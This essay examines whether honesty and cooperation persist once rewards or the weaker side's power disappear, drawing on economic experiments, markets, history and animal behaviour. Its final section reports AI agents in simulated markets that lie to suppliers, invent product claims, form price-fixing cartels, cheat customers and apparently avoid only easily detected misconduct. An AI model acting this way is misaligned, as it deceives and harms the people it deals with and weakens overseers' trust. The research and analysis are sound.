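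During the first week, players began cheating in earlier rounds, as backward induction suggests they should, but this shift then stopped. The researchers classed 58 people as self-interested players who had learned to cheat near the end. The other 36 rarely cheated first, even though many of their partners cheated them in the closing rounds. From the second day on, these steady cooperators earned less than everyone else. Their presence made it worthwhile for the self-interested players to cooperate until about round 8, and cooperation across the group stayed above 84%. In the researchers' simulations, cheating spread back to the first round when fewer than about 10% of players were steady cooperators.

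These 36 people are good evidence that some cooperation outlasts its reward, since they had hundreds of chances to learn that cheating at the end earned more. Their motives are less clear. Some said they wanted a good result for both players, and others mentioned fairness or guilt. But some thought cooperation made sense because the experiment was so long, and players could have guessed that they would meet the same people again. *Facing the Grim Truth* also found that some people were persistently biased towards cooperation when playing against robots. A robot has no welfare to protect, so at least some steady cooperation may come from habit or a personal rule.

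Another reason the steady cooperators lasted is that the experiment didn't remove or retrain people who earned less. Training every player to earn as much as possible would have taught the steady cooperators to cheat in the last rounds too.

### Taking away the power to refuse

Two simple games show how much generosity depends on the other side's power. In the *ultimatum game*, one person proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. In the *dictator game*, the first person decides the split and the second cannot refuse it. The difference between ultimatum offers and dictator gifts is an estimate of how much of the generosity depended on the power to refuse.

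Robert Forsythe and three colleagues compared the two games in 1994. When they used real money, dictators gave much less than proposers offered in the ultimatum game, so a taste for fairness could not by itself explain the generous offers. Across many experiments, ultimatum offers average roughly 40% of the money. In a 2011 meta-analysis of more than a hundred dictator game studies, Christoph Engel found an average gift of about 28%. By this rough comparison, the responder's veto accounts for just under a third of the average ultimatum offer.

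People differ widely in how much they give, which the average gift doesn't show. In Engel's data, about 36% of dictators gave nothing, 17% gave exactly half and 5% gave everything. Suppose a selfish proposer and a fair one are each splitting $10 with someone who would refuse less than $3. The selfish proposer offers $3 and the fair one offers $5. If the recipients can no longer refuse, the selfish proposer offers nothing and the fair one still offers $5. Someone who saw only the average offer would think both proposers had become somewhat less generous.

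The veto also works only because people are willing to use it. Someone who cared only about money would accept 10 cents rather than nothing, and a proposer who knew this would offer 10 cents. In practice, people often turn down low offers at their own expense. In Thompson's model, the threat to punish an AI for theft likewise works only if people would carry it out.

### What anonymity does to the remaining generosity

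A dictator has no reason to fear the receiver but may still care about the experimenter's opinion. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues tested this in 1994 with a procedure that kept even the experimenters from knowing who gave what. Nearly two thirds of the dictators gave nothing, a much larger share than in Engel's data as a whole. Some still gave money, so fear of being judged doesn't explain all of the generosity that remains when the receiver can't reject the offer.

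Whether the receiver knows that someone made a choice seems to matter less. Winking (2014), in *Anonymity versus Privacy in the Dictator Game*, points out that anonymous receivers usually know exactly what the other person did, but not who it was. Winking compared this with versions in which receivers knew less, for instance because the gift reached them as an unexplained bonus, and found little effect on donors.

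Reminders of other people's attention also have mixed effects. Several earlier studies found that pictures of eyes made people more cooperative. *A positive effect of flowers rather than eye images* found that in a large online dictator game, eyes raised gifts no more than a plain square did, while pictures of flowers produced the largest gifts. The paper suggests that eyes remind people that somebody might be watching, which is more believable in public than alone at a home computer.

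Removing anonymity has a clearer effect in repeated games, where players can build reputations. *Onymity promotes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* found that people cooperated more when their partners knew who they were. This might reflect warmth towards a familiar person or hope of better treatment later. *Know your neighbor* describes an experiment with Harvard undergraduates that separated these motives by comparing gifts to strangers, anonymous gifts to friends, and gifts to friends who would learn the giver's name. Only in the last case could the giver expect a favour in return.

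### Whether rewarded conduct becomes a habit

The experiments so far show that some people are generous without an obvious reward, but not where their generosity came from. According to the reply from cooperation, rewards can create it. Peysakhovich and Rand tested this in *Habits of Virtue* by placing each of 96 people at Harvard in one of two settings. In the cooperative setting, each round of a prisoner's dilemma had a seven-in-eight chance of leading to another with the same partner. In the other, the chance was one in eight and cheating a cooperator paid more. People played about 50 rounds in less than 20 minutes, and most learned to do what their setting rewarded.

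Everyone then made the same anonymous one-shot decisions. Those from the cooperative setting gave away 22.7% of their money in a dictator game, compared with 9.5% for those from the uncooperative setting. They also returned more to people who had trusted them with money (33.7% compared with 22.1%). Differences in wealth can't explain this, because the researchers gave the uncooperative group more money at the start to make up for its lower earnings. Offers in an ultimatum game differed less between the groups, perhaps because the receiver could reject an offer, which gave both groups a reason to make decent ones.

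One alternative explanation is that people from the cooperative setting treated the others in the room better because they thought better of them. To check this, Peysakhovich and Rand repeated the dictator game online with 237 Americans, whose gifts went to people who had taken no part in the earlier games. Those from the cooperative setting gave 27.4% of their money and the rest gave 16.5%. In another laboratory experiment, with 122 people, those from the cooperative setting spent more of their own money punishing strangers who had been selfish towards other strangers.

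These results are the most direct human evidence for the reply from cooperation. People who had been rewarded for cooperating later treated powerless strangers better than people from the other setting did, though they had nothing to gain. This looks like the first stage of an instrumental value becoming a terminal one. But the experiments had no neutral group, so they can't show whether the cooperative setting made people kinder or the other setting made them more selfish. If people arrived with generous habits and the other setting weakened them, the experiments show how bad incentives damage a disposition, which is much less encouraging for anyone who hopes to create one.

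The carry-over also depended on how people thought. Participants answered three puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. The setting affected later generosity among the 65 people who got at least one wrong, but had no clear effect among the 31 who got them all right. Peysakhovich and Rand conclude that rewarded behaviour becomes an intuitive default, which careful thinkers override when it no longer fits. If this is right, it supports Soares's worry that an AI might discard learned kindness when it examines itself. However, the group of 31 is small, and people who do well on puzzles may differ in other ways.

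### Later tests of the habit explanation

The study with 168 people described earlier used the same two chances of another round, but everyone played under both. Half started with the long games and half with the short ones. People who moved from long games to short ones cooperated fairly often at first, but they quickly learned to cheat and ended up cooperating less than people who had started with short games. Gifts in a final dictator game averaged about 19% of the money whichever kind came last, down from about 25% at the beginning. So the most recent setting had no visible effect on generosity, although the effects of the two settings may have cancelled out.

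Other experiments found that incentives to cooperate had some effect on later behavior. In one, people who had played under a central authority that punished free riders were more generous in a later dictator game, but no more willing to punish others directly. In *Short- & long-term effects of monetary and non-monetary incentives to cooperate*, Lefebvre and Stenger (2020) had people contribute to a shared fund under temporary rewards or penalties. After the incentives ended, contributions did not immediately fall to the level of a group that had never had them. Monetary penalties produced the highest contributions while in force, but the effects of rewards persisted more strongly, so the incentive that works best while it is in place may not be the best way to build a habit.

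Some experiences can make people less fair or less trusting. Peysakhovich and Rand list several earlier findings that don't fit theirs well. In one, time in a highly competitive market made people care much less about fairness in the ultimatum game, and the change lasted. In another, playing with strangers under a reputation system seemed to reduce trust afterwards. These findings matter because the reply from cooperation relies on competition and reputation. People may learn to cooperate for the sake of their ratings and feel less reason to do so once the ratings are gone.

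Some experiments have also contradicted the explanation based on intuition. If cooperation is a default that reflection overrides, hurrying people should make them more cooperative. Early experiments found this, but *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?* reports several failures to reproduce it. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* found that extreme time pressure and mental exhaustion favoured selfish choices, and argues that noticing how an unfamiliar game resembles everyday life may take effort. Defenders of the intuition account reply that regular participants in online experiments have learned that generosity isn't rewarded there. That would explain the failures, but it would also mean that a lifelong habit can fade after a few dozen anonymous games. These results weaken the proposed mechanism more than the idea that cooperation carries over from everyday life, which could work in some other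 way.

### Small stakes, short sessions and a lifetime of practice

In *Habits of Virtue*, the dictator had the equivalent of $3.33 to divide, so the difference between the two laboratory groups came to about 44 cents. People who keep a habit that costs them 44 cents may drop it when it costs a year's income. People who finished the long online experiment earned about $107 on average for nearly a month of play. The steady cooperators gave up real money, but far less than an agent would give up by sparing people whose land and energy it wanted.

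Most of the carry-over experiments also measured behaviour within minutes of the rewards ending. Peysakhovich and Rand don't claim to have changed anyone permanently, and they point to two studies in which cooperation decayed quickly once the rules stopped supporting it. They argue that everyday life constantly reinforces cooperative habits, so people keep applying them on the rare occasions when nobody can punish them. This may well explain why people are generous in laboratories. But it also means the habit may need regular reinforcement, which would stop for an agent that no longer depended on anyone.

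The participants had also spent their whole lives among parents, friends, teachers and employers who rewarded cooperation. Peysakhovich and Rand note that Western students almost never punish people for contributing generously to a group, while participants in countries with weaker institutions often do. Twenty minutes of games can shift habits that such an upbringing has formed in brains that evolved among other people. Experiments of this kind can't show what the same rewards would do to a mind that started without that upbringing or evolutionary history. The dictators in these studies also had complete power over only a few dollars for a few minutes, and they still depended on friends, employers and neighbours afterwards.

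## Records of markets, states and other species

Markets and governments involve much larger stakes than laboratory games, and their records cover years instead of minutes. But no experimenter randomly chose which sellers would leave a market or which states would become stronger, so most patterns in these records have more than one possible cause.

### What a bad rating costs an eBay seller

Buyers on eBay, an online auction site, rate the people who sell to them. Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, tracked sellers before and after their first negative rating. Sales had been growing by 5% a week and then shrank by 8% a week. At those rates, a seller with 100 sales a week would have 122 after four weeks without the bad rating and 72 with it.

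Later bad ratings did much less damage and arrived 25% faster than the first. Sellers may take less care once they have lost their spotless record, as one would expect if honesty depends on the value of future dealings. But buyers may also complain more readily about a seller someone else has already criticised. Or the seller's service may have been getting worse for an unrelated reason, which would explain the first bad rating as well as the later ones.

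Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and just before leaving, sellers received more negative ratings than their lifetime average. This looks like the cheating in the last rounds of laboratory games, since a seller who has decided to quit can take the money and send poor goods or nothing. But the same pattern would appear without anyone choosing to cheat if illness or a shortage of cash first caused late deliveries and then closed the business, or if bad ratings drove out honest but unlucky sellers.

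Ratings help buyers recognise bad sellers. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model of buyers' learning to eBay data and a survey. They estimate that after 25 transactions buyers can identify a seller's type more than 95% of the time, even though the ratings are biased. But buyers can't use the first 25 ratings to tell a seller who plans to cheat on the two-hundredth sale from one who never will. AI sellers also exploit weaknesses in reputation systems in simulated markets (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026, *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*).

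### The dispute over the Maghribi traders

Merchants relied on reputation long before online ratings existed. In the eleventh century, a group of Jewish merchants now called the Maghribi traders shipped goods around the Mediterranean through agents in distant ports, who could easily have stolen from them. Many of the traders' letters survived in the storeroom of a synagogue in Old Cairo.

The economic historian Avner Greif combined these letters with game theory in a series of articles beginning in 1989. He argued that the traders formed a coalition whose members hired one another as agents and reported misconduct by letter. If an agent cheated one member, all of them refused to employ him until he made amends. In one of Greif's examples, from around 1055, an agent in Jerusalem accused of embezzlement complained that merchants as far away as Sicily had stopped dealing with him.

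A cheat loses far more when many merchants boycott him than when only one does, but merchants he hadn't cheated needed a reason to join the boycott. Greif argued that a known cheat can expect little future work, so he has less to lose by cheating again and will stay honest only for higher pay. Even a merchant who doesn't care about the victim would therefore rather hire someone with a clean record.

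Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie reread Greif's evidence in 2012 and concluded that none of his examples shows that such a coalition existed. In their account, the traders used courts and legal agreements alongside informal pressure, and went into business with outsiders. Greif defended his reading in the same journal, arguing that courts were poorly suited to disputes over what an agent had done overseas.

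Both accounts give reputation a role, but they disagree about how much it could do without courts. If Edwards and Ogilvie are right, these traders are not an example of trade kept honest without courts, and an agent whom no court could reach would probably have been less honest. The letters also can't show how honest the agents would have been without pressure from either courts or reputation. The traders shared a religion and often had family ties, so they may have chosen agents they already had reason to trust.

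### Cleaner fish and their clients

The bluestreak cleaner wrasse, a small coral reef fish, eats parasites off other fish, which biologists call its clients. One cleaner can inspect about 2,300 clients and eat about 1,200 parasites in a day. But it prefers the mucus that protects a client's skin. A client often jolts when a cleaner bites it, so researchers count jolts to estimate how often cleaners cheat by eating mucus.

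Redouan Bshary and Alexandra Grutter published two experiments in 2006. In the first, client fish spent more time near a cleaner fish they had seen cooperating than near one whose conduct they hadn't seen. In the second, plastic plates stood in for clients and carried fish flakes and prawn, which cleaners prefer. Cleaners learned to eat more of the flakes when eating prawn from one plate made the researchers take away a second plate as well. In a 2011 study with live clients, Ana Pinto and co-authors found that cleaners caused fewer jolts when other clients were nearby.

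How well a cleaner treats a client depends a good deal on what the client can do about bad treatment. Clients that range over a wide area can switch cleaners after bad service, and cleaners tend to serve them before local clients that have no other cleaner within reach. Local clients may chase a cleaner that bites them. Cleaners rarely cheat predators, which can eat them.

Some cleaner fish behave well to attract clients they can exploit. In 2002 Bshary described cleaners that stroked small clients with their fins while larger fish were watching, then bit the larger fish when they came to be cleaned. Sobel's hostile adviser does much the same, answering minor questions honestly until an important one comes up and then lying.

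After cyclones and the coral bleaching of 2016, the number of cleaners at a site on the Great Barrier Reef fell by about 80%, much more than the number of clients, so the remaining cleaners had less need to attract clients. Zegni Triki and co-authors reported in 2018 that clients had become less choosy, and that in laboratory tests, cleaners caught there were less likely than those caught earlier to give up preferred food in front of an onlooker. This fits the idea that cleaners behave well only while clients have alternatives. But the disasters could also have had a similar effect through stress, poor food or the loss of the most capable fish.

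A cleaner fish need not understand reputation to behave this way, since it could learn by trial and error which behaviour keeps food within reach. Cleaner fish are good evidence that onlookers and competition can lead a simple learner to cooperate, but little evidence that it comes to care about its clients, because even experienced cleaners bite more when they have less to lose.

### Treaties as the balance of power changed

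The United States and American Indian nations kept making agreements as the United States became much stronger. Spirling (2014), in *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, summarises his statistical study of about 600 of these agreements, from 1784 to 1911. He made the texts machine-readable, measured how similar their language was, and used known examples to rank them by how harsh they were for the tribes that signed. The full article, *U.S. treaty making with American Indians*, tests whether an 1871 reform that ended the president's power to negotiate directly with tribes made the terms worse.

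It made little difference. Treaties had already become harsher about 50 years earlier, in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger and the tribes weaker. Spirling concludes that particular institutions matter little for the weaker party when the other side has overwhelming economic and military power.

Carlos, Feir and Redish reach a similar conclusion about power in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy*, which combines data on treaties, land transfers and population density for each decade. Transfers of Indigenous land sped up after even a small number of settlers moved into a neighbouring area. They also describe how one treaty could weaken a nation's position before the next. Losing territory made it harder for a society to maintain its laws and hold together, while the United States gained territory and its settlers often demanded more. Treaties also shifted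 the balance of power for nations that hadn't signed them.

The change in the 1820s may have had causes other than growing power. Early treaties were often meant to secure peace or trade, while later ones were meant to secure land, and a land treaty usually contains harsher demands even between equals. The mix of tribes that signed also changed. But a government that badly wants land still has to pay a good price if the owners can refuse, so greater demand for land can't by itself explain why the owners got worse terms. According to Plains Humanities, population shifted in favour of European Americans after 1812, and poverty and pressure from settlers left tribes with little choice but to sell.

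Spirling's scale measures what treaties demanded, not whether the United States kept its promises. A state that drives hard bargains but keeps them resembles the stationary bandit in the models of strong rulers. If it breaks its promises, the weaker side has nothing to rely on. Carlos and colleagues note that under good institutions, a later change in one side's strength would not force that side to renegotiate a contract it had already signed.

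In the 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie, the United States set aside the Black Hills of South Dakota for the Sioux and agreed that it could take the land only if three quarters of adult Sioux men signed. Congress stopped making treaties with Native nations in 1871 but agreed to honour the roughly 368 it had already ratified, according to American Indian magazine's *1871*. Prospectors found gold in the Black Hills in 1874, and in 1877 Congress broke the treaty by taking the hills under an agreement that only about a tenth of the men had signed.

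In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares treat such cases as the last round of a game. They argue that the colonising powers had no spotless reputation to protect and could see that no retaliation would follow. They add that the people in charge may have felt nothing about betraying foreigners who could no longer threaten them.

This probably describes the seizure of the Black Hills well, but it treats a state as a single agent. *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights* recounts that in the 1780s, settlers moved onto land that treaties guaranteed to tribes. George Washington feared a war, so he ordered the army to remove the settlers. Soldiers evicted some, but more kept coming. So even when the stronger side fears the weaker one and tries to keep its promise, the promise can fail if its leaders don't control everyone who can break it.

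### When dictators purge the people who helped them

Dictators depend on the officers around them, who can protect or overthrow them. A dictator who tries to remove these officers when a coup looks likely can provoke one. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, and within hours Musharraf's supporters had removed Sharif.

Sudduth (2016) argues in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* that dictators purge their rivals when a coup is temporarily unlikely to succeed. Suppose a coup has a 20% chance of success this year, but the officers expect that chance to recover to 50% next year. If a purge would cut next year's chance to 30%, the officers still do better to wait. The dictator can therefore keep weakening them until next year's chance is down to 20%, which prevents them from regaining their strength.

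To test this, Sudduth collected news reports of military purges under 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003. A purge occurred in 320 of 3,200 leader-years. Sudduth expected leaders who had just taken power in a coup to be unusually safe, because a successful coup shows other officers that the new leader has strong support. These leaders did face a lower risk of another coup at first, and they were more likely than other new leaders to purge officers. Leaders in general purged more, and removed more senior officers, when their estimated risk of a coup was low for their country.

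The pattern is unlikely to reflect new rulers punishing people who fought against them, because Sudduth left such cases out. It also held without purges of officers tied to the previous government. The difference faded after several years, whereas one caused by violent personalities should last. The low risk of a coup may explain only part of the difference, because leaders who came to power in a coup faced a clearly lower risk of another for only about two years but went on purging more than other leaders for about five.

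In *Brothers in Arms No Longer*, Goldring and Matthews (2023) studied which people these dictators purged. They followed 289 members of 32 ruling bodies that came to power through coups between 1948 and 2000. They counted a purge only when someone lost both their seat in the ruling body and every other powerful post.

| | Leading role in the coup | Minor role or none |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and security figures** | 14 of 82 purged (17%) | 4 of 114 purged (4%) |
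| **Civilians** | 1 of 9 purged (11%) | 12 of 84 purged (14%) |

Among military and security figures, those who had helped lead the coup were almost five times as likely to lose everything as those who had not. Goldring and Matthews think this is because the coup leaders had shown they were willing and able to overthrow a ruler. After the Iraqi coup of 1968, Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr removed the two generals who had led it with him. He kept Saddam Hussein, who had played a small part, and Saddam forced him out in 1979.

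The safest group in the table were military and security figures who had not led the coup. Dictators relied on them against protesters and foreign enemies, and had less reason to fear them. This supports the idea that dependence protects people. But most of the leading plotters also escaped a purge, so betrayal is a serious risk but not a certainty. The true risk may be higher than the table suggests, because the strict definition leaves out people such as Babrak Karmal, whom Afghanistan's ruler sent to Prague as an ambassador. However, Baturo and Olar (2026) point out in *Reshuffles or Dismissals* that autocrats also move and dismiss people for mundane reasons. Goldring and Matthews also didn't choose the ruling bodies they studied at random, and they describe their findings as associations.

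In the same supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares cite rulers who betrayed their backers once they no longer needed them. The data on purges fit a somewhat different explanation, that rulers remove helpers who might become dangerous again. People who could still switch off an AI, or build a rival to it, would be in a similar position to those helpers. The purges provide less evidence about how rulers treat former allies who are too weak to be useful or dangerous.

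### A treaty that the stronger side enforced

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some colonial governments mostly kept their deals and that many rulers rewarded their foreign supporters. The salmon fisheries of Washington State are a well-documented example of a stronger party keeping a burdensome promise. In treaties of the mid-1850s, tribes there gave up most of their land but kept the right to fish at their usual places "in common with" other citizens. For much of the next century, the state restricted tribal fishing and arrested people who relied on the treaties.

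In 1970 the federal government sued the state on the tribes' behalf. Judge George Boldt ruled in 1974 that the treaties entitled the tribes to as much as half of the fish that could safely be caught in the disputed waters, and the Supreme Court upheld most of the ruling in 1979. The tribes made up a very small part of the population and had been taking only a small share of the catch. Other fishermen lost income, and many defied the ruling, so the federal court took over much of the management of the fishery.

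The tribes couldn't have forced the United States to do this, but they had some power through lawyers, votes and a protest movement that had drawn national attention. The promise also had the force of law, since the American constitution makes treaties binding on the states. Other Americans rely on the same courts to protect their own rights, which gives the country a reason not to ignore judges whenever a weak party wins. Spirling's conclusion that institutions hardly matter when one side has overwhelming power therefore seems too strong as a general rule. But this protection came more than a century late, after the stronger side had taken most of the land.

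Promises are easier to keep when they cost little. The United States still sends cloth every year to the Haudenosaunee, a confederacy that includes the Seneca, under the 1794 Treaty of Canandaigua. The treaty also guaranteed the Seneca their land, but in the 1960s the government flooded about 10,000 acres of it behind the Kinzua Dam. The cloth costs a few thousand dollars a year. To keep its promise about the land, the government would have had to give up the dam or build it somewhere else.

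### Lost wallets

The strongest evidence that people are honest without much reward comes from a field experiment that Alain Cohn and three co-authors published in 2019. Their assistants took 17,303 wallets to the front desks of banks, hotels, museums and other institutions in 355 cities in 40 countries. Each assistant claimed to have found the wallet in the street, asked an employee to deal with it, and left. The wallets were transparent and held business cards with the owner's email address, and some also held about $13 in local currency. The researchers recorded whether anyone emailed the owner.

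Employees reported about 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tried a larger sum:

| Money in the wallet | Share reported in the three countries |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| About $13 | 61% |
| About $94 | 72% |

A larger sum made employees more likely to write to the wallet's owner, though it should have made them less likely to if people were honest only when dishonesty paid badly. Cohn and co-authors suggest two reasons. One is concern for the owner. Most of the wallets contained a key, which was useful only to the owner, and employees were less likely to report a wallet with money if it had no key. The other is that people don't want to see themselves as thieves. In surveys, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money.

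Fear of punishment may also explain the results, because the employees were at work and somebody had seen them accept the wallet. An owner who has lost $94 is also more likely to come looking for it. The researchers found no sign that security cameras or the presence of other people explained the results, but the employees may still have worried about a complaint to their employer. They had much less at stake than a government that wants land or a dictator who fears a coup.

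Other researchers dispute whether an email is a good measure of honesty. In the original study, someone who put the wallet in a drawer and waited for the owner counted as dishonest. In 2023, Qian Yang and co-authors published a repeat of the experiment in China, which had one of the lowest reporting rates, and also checked whether they could get the wallets back. About as many people sent emails as in the original study, but many who hadn't written had kept the wallet safe. The original figures therefore probably underestimate honesty in some places, and differences between countries may partly reflect different customs for handling lost property. Customs can't so easily explain the effect of money, because the original researchers randomly chose which employees in each country received a wallet containing money.

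## How AI agents behave when honesty and profit diverge

The agents in these experiments are large language models, which read and write text. Researchers can start fresh copies of a model in the same market and change one rule at a time. This is close to having the same merchant live through the same year with and without courts, which is impossible with people. The model's *weights*, the internal numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed, so the experience can't make it more or less honest in any lasting way. It can only respond to its instructions, the rules and the record of what has happened so far.

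### Experts whose customers can't check their work

A car owner usually can't tell, even after the repair, whether the gearbox needed replacing. Economists call such services *credence goods* because the customer has to take the seller's word. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated such a market with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 playing every seller and customer.

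Four experts competed for four customers. Each customer had a problem that was equally likely to be small or big, and only the experts could tell which. A cheap treatment cost the expert 2 points and fixed only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and fixed both kinds. A cured customer gained 10 points, but customers paid whether or not the treatment worked. A customer who stayed home got 1.6 points. Experts announced their prices in advance and could then cheat by giving the cheap treatment for a big problem, giving the expensive one for a small problem, or charging for the expensive treatment after giving the cheap one.

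In one version the agents met only once. Experts with no stated goal asked for about 5 points for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one, and they always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge the higher price. A customer who accepted would lose 3 points on average, because the cheap treatment would fail half the time, and the customers stayed away.

Trade revived when the same eight agents met for 16 rounds. Experts cut their prices, and from about the fourth round nearly all customers bought, but most experts kept cheating. Among experts told to maximise their own payoff, competition pushed the price of the expensive treatment down to roughly 4 to 6 points. At a price of 5, an expert loses 1 point by treating a big problem properly and gains 3 by giving the cheap treatment instead. Erlei and Meub conclude that customers looked at how low the prices were and ignored the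 incentives those prices gave experts.

In half of the repeated markets, customers could recognise experts from earlier rounds but couldn't find out how those experts had treated other customers.

| Goal given to experts | Could customers recognise experts? | Customers' total points | Everyone's total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 103 | 234 |
| None | Yes | 184 | 322 |
| Maximise own payoff | No | 160 | 244 |
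| Maximise own payoff | Yes | 55 | 155 |

If all four customers had stayed out of the market, they would have had a total of 102 points, while fully honest trade would have produced 384 for the whole market. Being able to recognise experts helped customers a lot when the experts had no stated goal, but hurt them badly when the experts were self-interested. Even where it helped, experts under-treated big problems only about 6 percentage points less often. Customers kept returning to experts who had cost them money as long as the price was low. A grim-trigger player would have stopped dealing with those experts, and without that threat the experts had little reason to change.

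This was a hard test for reputation because the records were private and everyone knew which round was the last. By backward induction, selfish experts should ignore their reputations under these conditions. Still, when people played the same game in a laboratory, reputation helped more consistently than it did here.

Two other changes made a bigger difference. One was a liability rule that forced experts to fix every problem. It brought in all the customers even when the agents met only once, although selfish experts still overcharged them. The other was a sentence in the instructions that told experts to care only about fairness, or only about the two sides' combined payoff. These experts rarely left a big problem untreated, and the market's total rose to between 340 and 350 points. Those told to care about fairness often wasted money by giving the expensive treatment for small problems,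 apparently to make payoffs more equal. Those told to care about the combined payoff were honest at their own expense, because they set prices so low that together they lost about 60 points.

### Penalties for lies that nobody can check

A shopping site can rarely test whether a jacket is waterproof, but it can count complaints. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a complaint-based penalty for AI sellers that write their own product listings. Several models that were told to be honest still invented product features in 63–80% of listings when under pressure from competitors.

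Complaints are a poor guide to lying, for two reasons. Satisfied buyers sometimes complain by mistake, so a penalty for every complaint also hurts honest sellers. And buyers look less closely at the claims of a highly rated seller, so a good name makes lies safer. The penalty allows for both:

**rating lost = c × (1 + λ × current rating) × (complaint rate − τ)**

Ratings run from 0 to 1, and a seller whose complaint rate is below τ loses nothing. Above τ, c sets the overall size of the penalty, and λ makes it heavier for sellers with high ratings. In the simulated market, τ was about 0.075 and λ about 3.6, so a seller with complaints from 5% of buyers keeps its full rating. If 20% complain, a seller at the bottom of the scale loses 0.125c and one at the top loses 0.575c, or 4.6 times as much. Buyers are assumed to be 4.6 times less likely to complain when a top-rated seller misleads them,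 and the heavier penalty makes up for the missing complaints. A real site would have to estimate that number, since it can't see which buyers a seller has misled.

The penalty protected buyers even from sellers that kept lying, because a lower rating reduced those sellers' sales. Sellers invented far fewer features when the software sent them a short note after each drop in their rating, suggesting that they reconsider whatever might have reduced their sales. Stating the reputation rule in their instructions didn't produce the same self-correction, so a language model can fail to respond to a market's rewards for honesty.

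Yang and colleagues also tested sellers whose ratings stayed high whatever they wrote, and these sellers kept inventing features freely. The researchers wanted this contrast because they regard honesty based on self-interest as more robust than obedience to an instruction. It is more robust while lying lowers a seller's rating. But a seller that lies only when lying doesn't reduce its sales is behaving just like the profit-seeking bicycle seller.

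### Deposits instead of ratings

Lei and colleagues, whose simulated AI sellers exploited the weaknesses of a rating system, tried to remedy this by letting sellers back their claims with a deposit. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, played both sellers and buyers. For each product, a seller chose the real quality, the advertised quality, and whether to post a deposit. Buyers discovered the real quality only after paying. They could then leave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which other buyers saw after a delay. If the seller had posted a deposit, the buyer could also pay a small fee to challenge the claim, and collected the deposit if the claim was false.

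Sellers misrepresented their products when ratings were the only deterrent. Requiring a deposit, which sellers lost if a deceived buyer challenged them, reduced misrepresentation and left the market better off, even when the researchers tempted sellers with messages about financial trouble. Suppose a good product costs $3 more to make than a bad one, and the deposit is $5. Passing off the bad product as good saves the seller $3 but loses the $5 if the buyer challenges, so it is profitable only if fewer than 60% of deceived buyers challenge.

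The discount factor doesn't appear in this calculation because a deposit punishes a lie on the same sale. It would therefore work equally well in the last round, whereas a rating punishes a lie through later sales and stops deterring a seller who is about to leave. Someone the seller can't bribe or overpower has to hold the money. Sellers could also choose not to post a deposit, so the method depends on buyers being wary of claims made without one.

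### A simulated year with a vending machine

The best-known test of AI agents in business is *Vending-Bench 2*, made by the San Francisco start-up Andon Labs. A model gets $500, a vending machine and one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It looks for suppliers on the internet, bargains with them by email, moves stock and sets prices. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. A single run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The model is told that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts.

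In a competitive version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay one another, but Andon scores each one separately.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released early in 2026, finished the solo test with about $8,000. In the Arena it organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that it also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied this months later. According to Claude World, an unofficial website about Anthropic's models, Opus 4.6 falsely told one supplier that it bought from nobody else and got a 40% price cut. Its successor, Opus 4.7, also lied to suppliers and denied customers refunds.

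The next model in the series, Opus 4.8, behaved better and earned much less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no lies of the earlier kind. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices with rivals, though less often than before, in one case raising the price of its main drinks by about a third. Most of its losses came from bad judgement. It sent fraudulent wholesalers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 had, including over $9,000 for a worthless "membership" in a single run, and it often left the machine nearly empty. Opus 4.7 also talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. Some of that gap may be due to Opus 4.8's honesty, since Opus 4.7 got its prices partly by lying.

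Opus 4.8 also gave different reasons than older models for turning down shady deals. It mostly wrote about what might happen if it broke the rules, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written about ethics and integrity. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what drives its choices, but if it does here, Opus 4.8's clean record is better evidence of the penalties it expected than of its disposition.

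Lying returned in June with another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it told a supplier about a cheaper rival quote that didn't exist. In the Arena, it was the only model that proposed fixing prices. Earlier in the run it had called price-fixing unethical and illegal even in a simulation, but later it considered presenting such a deal as "market stabilization". Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon tried to make it do so. Andon tentatively suggests that Fable 5 avoided acts that were easy to detect, regardless of how harmful they were. If so, it closely resembles Hume's sensible knave, though Andon warns against concluding too much from one test.

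Anthropic announced Opus 5 in July as the least deceptive of its recent models, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. In the Arena, it invented competitors' quotes and joined price-fixing schemes, after noting at one point that price-fixing could break American competition law. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its rivals, while the GPT model broke two and Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot, broke one. Opus 5 paid out $8.54 in refunds across six games. It is hard to say whether breaking the truces went against the model's intended values. Breaking a promise to keep prices high is dishonest towards the rival, but it benefits customers, who pay more when sellers cooperate to fix prices.

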